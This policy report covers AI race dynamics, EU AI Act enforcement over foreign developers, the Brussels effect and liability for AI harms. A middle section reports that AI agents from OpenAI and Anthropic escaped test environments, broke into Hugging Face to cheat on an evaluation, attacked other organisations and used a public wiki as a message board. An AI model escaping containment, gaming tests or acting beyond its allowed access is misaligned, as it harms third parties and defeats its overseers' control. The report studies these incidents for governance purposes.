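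According to Rendall and colleagues, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used this kind of reasoning in 2024 to argue that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead to make AI safe. They object that an American attempt to gain a decisive advantage might provoke China to race or even to attack first. They also doubt that the American government would treat safety as an important goal. In the example, a leader that spends no time on precautions leaves the risk at 20%, the same as if the rival had won.

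An American company that stops for seven months may also lose to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. A law that slowed all American companies equally would let them use the country's lead over China without losing ground to each other. If the aim of staying ahead is to have time for safety, that is a reason for domestic rules, provided they delay companies by less than the lead.

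### A country with no lead to lose

If only the first system matters, extra care by a country that is already behind does not change the risk of catastrophe. Suppose its developers are eight months behind the leader and spend another seven months on safety. They finish fifteen months after the leader instead of eight, but the leader's system comes first either way. The race argument therefore gives this country no safety reason to drop its precautions, unless dropping them would put it in the lead.

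Now suppose that the second system matters too. Both countries build one, and either system can cause a catastrophe. If each has a 20% risk and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 36%.

If the country that is behind spends seven months on safety, its own system's risk falls to 6%, and the total becomes

1 − (0.80 × 0.94) = 24.8%.

The careful country's precautions lower the world's risk by 11.2 percentage points, even though it finished last and its rival did nothing. The benefit would be smaller if the two risks were linked. If both systems had the same hidden flaw and always failed together, the careless system would still fail in 20% of cases, and the other country's precautions would prevent none of those failures.

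Countries have less reason to take such care when others share the benefit, because each still bears the whole delay that its own caution causes. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version of their race model in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. With enmity at 0.9 and both states contributing equally to the risk, states that know nothing about capabilities choose only 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

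Most non-frontier countries will not build a system of this kind. In the example, that leaves the total risk at the leader's 20%, and relaxing domestic rules would not reduce it. A non-frontier country could still slow a careful leader, for instance by withholding chips or imposing rules that delay its research everywhere. A rule that only delays sales to French customers costs the leader some revenue but does not stop its work on the next model.

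### Abiri's case against giving up rules for speed

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of removing safety rules to win an AI race. He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and getting ahead brings more security than the rules would have provided.

Abiri cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gap narrowed even though America had much more computing power and investment. He explains that know-how spreads through cheaper computing, published models,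 theft and researchers who change jobs.

That evidence shows that followers learn quickly, but not that leads disappear. A follower can match each winter's best American model by the next summer and still be behind the current one. Stanford HAI still found a small American lead in March 2026. Some of the earlier narrowing may also reflect the limits of the tests, since models that answer nearly every question correctly all get similar scores.

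On the second assumption, the previous section found that even broad rules explain only a small part of Europe's lag. Abiri adds examples of regulators that work quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and this cut their average authorisation time by 40%. Companies that finished the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though this may be partly because the regulator admitted promising companies.

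These examples show that regulators can cut delays, but the remaining delays may still be too long for AI. A 9.9-month review is longer than the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimates. Abiri also mentions that Chinese regulators held back a chatbot from the technology company Baidu for about six months. He uses the case to show that China regulates too, but it also shows that a safety review can use up most of a lead. He says most leading Chinese models later got through in weeks, once companies had standard paperwork to follow. Reviews that short use up much less of a lead.

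Abiri's evidence on the third assumption covers three periods. In the near term, he says, rules can require labels on AI-generated images and make online platforms responsible for foreseeable harm. Without such rules, fakes are easy to spread. In May 2023, a false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. For the next few years, he is more worried about biological weapons, where screening DNA orders and testing models could keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. For the long term, he fears that countries in a hurry will deploy systems they cannot control.

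Many of these protections, such as labels on fake pictures and checks on DNA orders, do not slow a country's frontier developers. The choice is harder for rules that do cause delay, such as long tests before a developer may continue training. Abiri defends those rules mainly by citing the danger of losing control. He points out that being first does not make a system safe, and that a rival can steal it and remove its safeguards.

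Supporters of speed reply that safety research needs the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this view. Findings about weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and advanced AI can do some of the research. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still struggle to correct them. He attributes this to a lack of understanding. Both views could be true, and a law can let researchers study a model while barring the company from selling it.

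### Why a short lead might still be decisive

The best reply to Abiri is that progress may speed up. AI systems already do much of the programming behind new AI systems. If they also take over most of the research, each generation could help build the next one faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who expect an intelligence explosion think that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a decisive advantage is close.

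If the leader is seven months ahead when its systems begin to make research ten times faster, it will make seventy months of progress at the old speed before its rival reaches the same point. Its lead in capability would then be ten times larger, even though the rival would still be seven months behind. Past evidence that rivals catch up within months would therefore be a poor guide.

This does not make a decisive advantage certain. Even with faster programming, chip factories still have to be built and experiments still need computing power. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent opponent. Others expect spies to make any lead temporary. A leader with a large software advantage might therefore have only a limited time to turn it into military or economic power.

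Abiri accepts part of the reply, writing that giving up rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. But he also thinks a very fast race would make a loss of control more likely. In the worked example, his worry would be justified if rapid research raised the risk of an unsafe system from 20% to 40%. Seven months of care would then lower the risk only to 26%, which is still higher than the 20% risk from careless development at the slower speed.

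### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

A lead matters most when it is measured in progress rather than months. A government can use Epoch AI's seven-month average to estimate how long a leader could delay, but not how much more the leader's system can do at the end of that time. If Chinese models stay seven months behind while research accelerates, each month of lead becomes more valuable and the case for protecting it grows stronger. Abiri's argument holds if the gap instead shrinks as fast as research speeds up.

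If the first developer to build a powerful AI system is careful, how long that keeps everyone safe depends on how quickly others gain the same capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the most advanced models by only about four months. If that lag holds for far more dangerous systems, a safe first system would protect the world for only a few months, unless its owner used that time to strengthen defences or stop other developers. If five carelessly built systems followed, each with an independent 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 67%.

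Whether rivals respond to restraint is harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, because its public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest it. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

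Abiri describes Chinese leaders as already thinking competitively. In 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to take the high ground in important AI technologies. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that was in the draft. Abiri sees this as an effort to keep developers moving quickly, though he acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the government makes such decisions. Both accounts could be right if China wants a strong AI industry but has not yet decided to gamble on superintelligence.

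In some models, restraint works better when the other side gets something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Neither country needs an outside authority to enforce the pact. No government has tested such a bargain on frontier AI, and no leading country has paused its AI development long enough to see how its rival responds. It would be useful evidence if Chinese rules, spending or secrecy changed soon after the United States tightened or relaxed its safety rules, especially if nothing else explained the timing.

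## Writing rules that bind developers based abroad

A government outside the US cannot order a company in San Francisco to test its models, but it can make testing a condition of selling them in its own country. The duty then applies to any company that sells there, wherever it trains its models. The EU's AI Act works this way. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there whom officials can contact.

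### What access to a market is worth

This approach fails if the company would rather leave than comply. Let *P* be its yearly profit from the country, *C* the extra yearly cost of following the country's rules, *F* the largest possible fine and *p* the chance of having to pay it in a given year. The company gains by staying if

*P* > *C* + *pF*.

Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $50 billion and keeps 30% of its local sales as profit. Compliance costs an extra $10 million a year, the largest fine is 3% of worldwide sales ($1.5 billion), and the chance of paying it is 5% a year. The right-hand side is then $10 million plus 5% of $1.5 billion, or $85 million.

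| Country's share of the developer's sales | Local profit per year | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3 billion | Stays |
| 1% | $150 million | Stays, by a small margin |
| 0.5% | $75 million | Leaves |

A fine based on worldwide sales is therefore a strong deterrent in a large market but may drive companies out of a small one. If the smallest country in the table reduced its maximum fine to a tenth, the right-hand side would fall to $17.5 million and the developer would stay. The country could also reduce *C* by asking for copies of documents that the developer already prepares for the EU. The formula leaves out politics. A company might leave a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying that market's rules, or stay in an unprofitable one for its reputation.

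### What the AI Act requires

The Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a second set for the most advanced. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must also give information to the authorities and to companies that build products on their models.

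The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, so its first duty can arise before the model is on sale. It must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

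These duties are broad, and a company may not know how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, gives more detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it but must still obey the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies that do not sign must meet the same duties in another way.

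### From a question to a fine

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that can enforce these rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of 27. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but not these enforcement powers.

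The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, the Office has four formal powers, set out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or have others test it, and demand access for this purpose |
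| Order (Article 93) | Make the provider carry out a neglected duty or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Providers also risk a fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model is safe. This helps a regulator that knows less than the company, because the regulator can punish the company for hiding a possible danger without first proving that the danger exists.

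The procedure gives companies several chances to cooperate. If a company ignores a first request for information, the Commission can fine it only after sending a second, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

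The Commission's procedure for restricting a model is fair to companies, but it takes time. Open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by about four months. If the procedure takes longer than that, the Commission may restrict one model when people can already download another with the same abilities.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these rules came less than two weeks before the powers to enforce them took effect. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two models, including OpenAI's flagship, had escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's working systems. *EU AI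 Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the test they were taking.

Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of its own tests, which Schwab and colleagues cite. In ten test runs, it counted nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. One company's carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain these events.

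The EU first responded by holding talks with both companies, as Commission officials said on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI gave notice after the blog post appeared.

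In October, the Commission sent both companies formal questions about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the news report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, it followed up by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, as Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

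On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers a test in California

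The agents escaped during research, and the AI Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Legal experts told reporters in October that this exemption might put both incidents outside the Commission's authority.

There is also a good argument for reading the exemption narrowly. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. If the exemption covered everything that happens in a laboratory, the word "development" would have little effect. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

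Whether a model is already sold in the EU probably matters too. If it is, a new test of it is hard to describe as pre-market research, so the exemption fits unreleased models better. A country writing a new law could avoid this dispute by requiring developers with local customers to report any escape of their agents, whether or not they sell the model involved.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap, because the Act requires reports of "serious" incidents without making clear how serious they must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident (*OpenAI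 n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI did file a report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.

A study that Schwab and colleagues discuss compared the EU's reporting rules with California's and found further gaps. Neither set of rules requires companies to report near misses or has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If an AI agent enters ten systems and does little damage in each, regulators may never hear of it, although the pattern would be more worrying than a single costly failure.

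### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office asked how developers protect their models from theft by humans or by AI. The requests also covered the access developers give to outside testers and how they monitor the use of models after release. Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Most of the August requests went to companies not already in close contact with the office.

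On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December, the Commission had not gone beyond requesting information from either OpenAI or Anthropic.

Four months is too short to call this a failure, and the questions have probably already given European officials information they would not otherwise have. But the answers are still the company's own account of itself. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several think tanks ask the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results independently. This requires access to the models, as well as people who can test them.

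The EU has made some progress on access. It spent months, until June, seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By 10 September, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

Staff are scarcer. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

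About 40 specialists could examine a handful of frontier models closely, but not the models of 30 companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. This advice is more pressing for a smaller country, which may be able to hire only five or ten specialists.

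### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

Even perfect enforcement in Europe would protect only European customers unless developers changed their practices worldwide. Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", gives five conditions under which one market's rules spread around the world. The market must be large, with a capable regulator and the political will to set strict standards. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies must find it too difficult or expensive to follow different standards in different places.

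The EU meets the first condition. It has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, and almost every leading American developer has signed at least part of its Code. But a shortage of computing power could weaken the EU's position. If a developer can't serve all its existing customers, it can sell them the capacity Europeans would have used, so leaving Europe would cost it little.

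Whether the EU has a capable regulator is less certain. The AI Office has wide legal powers, but few people to use them.

The EU has shown the political will to pass a law, but how strict that law is for frontier developers is disputed. If the legal scholar Philipp Hacker is right that its rules require no more than minimum industry practice, developers can easily follow them everywhere, but doing so will not make their models much safer.

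The fourth condition holds for customers, because Europeans will not move abroad to use a different chatbot. Developers therefore cannot easily escape a rule tied to the place of sale without giving up sales there. They could escape a rule tied to the place of training much more easily, by renting a data centre in another country.

### Whether developers can comply only in Europe

The fifth condition is the most disputed. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that AI rules are easier to follow in one market alone than privacy rules were. Companies rebuilt their data systems to obey the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum that local law requires.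 Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

Iradukunda argues that the Code is already the standard for all customers of the developers who sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model as a whole, not to the products built on it, and adapting a model to each market would be expensive.

Whether a developer applies a strict measure worldwide probably depends on the measure. It will do so if keeping two versions of its product costs more than extending the measure to everyone. Suppose a European rule makes a model refuse some questions about biology, and applying it worldwide would lose the developer $50 million in sales outside Europe. If a second version costs $10 million to maintain, the developer will probably split its product. If the lost sales are only $2 million, it will apply the rule everywhere.

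The table applies the same reasoning to the main types of safety measure.

| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? | Likely benefit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Writing risk assessments for officials | Yes, easily | Little, unless someone publishes them |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because the results apply to every copy of the model | The developer learns of a danger, but may still sell the model elsewhere |
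| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, by maintaining a second version | Large if a second version is expensive |
| Monitoring users of a hosted model | Yes, by customer location | Uncertain |
| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy | Large |
| Delaying release until the risk is acceptable | Yes, by releasing the model elsewhere first | None |

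Security and testing rules are therefore the most likely to have a Brussels effect. A model file stolen from a server in Texas is as useful to the thief as one stolen in Frankfurt, so protecting only the European copies would not protect the model. A developer can easily make separate decisions about releasing a model in Europe and elsewhere, although release may be the decision that matters most. If the Commission blocked a dangerous model in Europe, the developer could still sell it to a criminal in another country who attacks European hospitals.

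Outsiders can look for evidence of splitting by putting the same dangerous requests to the European and American versions of a service and comparing the answers, or by comparing the safety reports that the company publishes in each place. A growing difference would support Christoph's argument.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have already treated Europe differently in several well-known cases.

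| Product | What happened | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about four weeks | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot (2023) | Opened in the US and UK in March and in the EU in July | Privacy |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | Meta did not license the versions that can read images to people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence (2024–2025) | Reached iPhones in the EU about five months after those in the US | Competition |

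These cases show that companies will delay products even in a market as large as the EU, so smaller countries should take the risk of delay seriously. But they are weak evidence about the AI Act's safety duties, because all the delays began before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and the disputes were mostly about personal data or opening platforms to competitors.

A country may have to wait for reasons other than strict local rules. In June 2026, an export-control directive from the American government took two of Anthropic's models offline. Cornelißen advises European businesses to plan for the possible loss of a model and to try out a replacement in advance, which is sensible whichever government causes the interruption.

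A delay can also help, because customers in the first countries to get a model may find a serious flaw before the model reaches other countries. But if a country waits five months for a model that finds security holes, attackers abroad have the better tool for those five months. A government could reduce this problem by letting hospitals and network operators use a model under supervision while its general release is under review.

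### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Few other countries have tried to regulate frontier developers the way the EU does. The best evidence is the study by Schwab and colleagues of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They accepted only original texts, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. They recorded a confirmed absence when a complete search found nothing in an area, which distinguishes countries with no rule from countries nobody has examined.

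Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, and only five had more than one provision in each. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as strategies, guidance and proposals. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Many governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of them can act on what they find. Binding duties usually come from older laws and fall on the companies that use AI. For example, a bank might have to tell its financial supervisor that an AI system had failed, while the company that built the underlying model would have no duty to tell anyone.

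The 22% figure is a count, so a vague sentence in a national strategy counts as much as a detailed legal duty. A country with one strong law may also be safer than a country with ten weak ones. The study leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. It also stops at 30 July, and some of the countries are still writing laws. Schwab and colleagues say the drafts in Kenya and Nigeria include some of the most demanding duties for providers in their sample.

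The finding about evaluation duties is more useful to a government than the percentage because it identifies a specific gap. A country that already has a testing body could give that body the right to demand access to a model and to require the developer to respond to its findings. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps on their own, before they agree internationally on which abilities to ban.

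### Leicht's case against regulating foreign developers

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that governments should not spend their effort on writing rules for developers based abroad. He agrees with supporters of the Brussels effect that developers cannot easily build wholly separate products for a large market, so conditions of sale become rules about how they develop AI. But he expects such rules to fail for political reasons. When a requirement becomes a real burden, a frontier developer can ask the American government for help, and European leaders fear retaliation.

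Recent events partly support his view. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A country smaller than the EU would find such a threat harder to resist.

Leicht also thinks the opportunity has passed. He argues that rules using a market to influence foreign companies work best when technical officials negotiate them with little public attention and companies get used to them before opposition forms. The EU's privacy law may have succeeded this way. AI is now a major political issue, so opposition comes earlier.

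He doubts that the benefits justify the effort even if the rules survive. He praises the Code's safety chapter as effective, but is unsure how much transparency it adds beyond California's Senate Bill 53, which covers the same American companies.

Leicht calls the approach counterproductive for two reasons. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", which hurts Americans who want similar laws. In other countries, safety advocates lose influence when they ask their government to use its limited leverage for a global goal instead of the national interest. He would prefer these advocates to work on protection against misuse and on the economic effects of AI.

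Schwab and colleagues accept that individual middle powers cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories. But they think these countries can build the practical parts of a future system, such as common definitions, testing methods and channels for reporting incidents. A government with these in place can act faster if a serious accident changes the politics.

Events since August also count against the strongest version of Leicht's view. The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, and both OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's questions. California's law gives European officials no right to demand those answers. But these steps cost the companies little, and Leicht's prediction is about what happens when a rule becomes expensive.

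His point about public attention could also work the other way. The summer's incidents drew more attention to AI safety and led to calls for tougher enforcement in Europe. In the United States, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Leicht expected that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European regulation of American companies. But an unpopular industry may find it harder to persuade its government to start a trade dispute on its behalf.

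The claim that making rules takes resources from other work is stronger for campaigners than for governments. A small advocacy group may have to choose between lobbying for the Code and helping hospitals prepare for attacks. A government already has separate officials for market regulation and cybersecurity, but when the United States threatens tariffs, it must decide which of its policies are worth a trade dispute.

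The best test of Leicht's main prediction would be a burdensome order from the Commission. If the Commission required OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a model or change how they run internal tests, and the order stayed in force despite American pressure, the prediction would be wrong. If the Commission found a serious breach and then accepted weak commitments after a tariff threat, Leicht would be largely right.

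### What conditions of sale cannot reach

A country has no sales to restrict if a developer never sells a model there. The developer might only have customers elsewhere, or it might keep its strongest model for its own research. The EU has some influence over OpenAI's unreleased models because OpenAI wants to keep selling its other products in Europe, but it has no such influence over a laboratory with no European business.

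Internal deployment is harder to regulate, even when the developer has local customers, because outsiders often do not know it is happening. An inspector in Brussels cannot see an experiment in California unless the developer describes it or gives access. One warning sign would be officials repeatedly learning about incidents from victims, journalists or blog posts. The AI Office's confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers may help, but employees abroad may fear punishment under contracts that EU law does not govern.

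Regulators can lose all control of an open-weight model once it is released. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the models have systemic risk. The Commission can therefore demand tests of such a model and order its provider to withdraw it, but withdrawal does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Regulation is therefore most useful before release, though even then a foreign developer with no business in Europe may ignore the rules.

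Foreign governments are harder to bind than foreign companies. The AI Act excludes systems that companies supply only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found similar exceptions in many other jurisdictions. No European fine applies to a foreign intelligence agency that trains its own model or uses a stolen one. A foreign government can also forbid its companies to share information or give outside testers access. A developer would then have to break either its own country's law or the law of the country where it sells, and it is likely to obey its own government, which can arrest its executives.

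## Setting liability so that developers take care

The threat of having to pay damages can make a developer take care before any harm occurs, even where no rule sets out what it must do. We assume for now that the developer, its victims and the court are all in one country.

### How the threat of damages changes a decision

A developer keeps the profits from its model, but if the model helps someone shut down a power grid, most of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call this an externality. Liability makes the developer pay for the damage.

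Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 3% to 1%. The expected harm falls by $200 million, from $300 million to $100 million. A developer that would have to pay for all the harm takes the precaution, because it saves twice what it costs.

Now suppose the developer has only $2 billion, so victims could never recover more than that. The precaution then saves the company only 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, so the company skips it. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it can affect even a large, honest company if it is worth much less than the harm it might cause.

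In general, a developer that cares only about money takes a precaution if

*K* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *q* × *R*

where *K* is the cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of harm without and with it, *q* is the chance that victims sue and win, and *R* is the amount they can then recover. In the example, *R* must be above $5 billion for the precaution to pay, even if victims are certain to win. If the developer could pay the full $10 billion, it would still skip the precaution unless victims had more than a 50% chance of winning.

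### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says that a government can make companies pay for harm without knowing which steps would make a model safe. A court also decides after a failure has revealed something about the model, while a regulator has to decide beforehand.

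But liability can discourage developers from learning about risks. If a company tests a model and finds a danger, its records may later help victims prove that it knew. Because of this problem, Ketan Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (Tort law lets people sue over harms other than breaches of contract.) A legal duty to test would take away the company's choice of whether to test.

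Developers' limited ability to pay for harm is a reason to favour regulation over liability. Weil says in the interview that insurance policies usually pay out at most about $10 billion. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths, far fewer than an engineered pandemic could cause.

Frontier developers also have a good chance of escaping lawsuits. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because a developer that hosts its model may have logs showing who used it for an attack, but nobody keeps such logs for a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by releasing a model's weights,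 even though this is more dangerous than hosting it.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, as Shavell explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Regulators have to check companies even when nothing has gone wrong. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because regulators would have only a few developers to check. Lawsuits can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements, which do little to clarify the law for other companies.

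Some of these considerations favour regulation and others favour liability, and *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than relying on one. In the worked example, a regulator could require the $100 million precaution that the developer with $2 billion would skip. Suppose the developer also knows of a $5 million fix, unknown to the regulator, that cuts the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. Even though the developer can lose only $2 billion, the fix saves it $10 million in expected damages, so liability is enough to make it act.

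### What a victim must prove

Suppose a model under test writes a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. Under a negligence rule, the machines' owners must show that the developer was careless in containing the model and that proper care would have stopped the worm. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the developer's model caused the damage.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
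|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | The developer was careless, and its carelessness caused the harm | The model caused the harm |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the developer, in records of its tests and decisions | Partly the developer, in records of how people used the model |
| Misuse by a third party | The developer pays if it failed to take reasonable steps against it | The developer pays however careful it was, unless the law makes an exception |
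| Reward for inventing new precautions | Weak, because following good existing practice is usually enough | Strong, if the developer can pay for the harm |

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" for victims, because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. Weil also sees the difficulty Ramakrishnan describes, that a victim who proves the developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented the injury. This is hard to show when nobody can trace how the model reached its decision.

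Victims can make detailed claims about a developer's conduct, as one of the first lawsuits shows. The family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, and the case doesn't show that victims can prove such claims.

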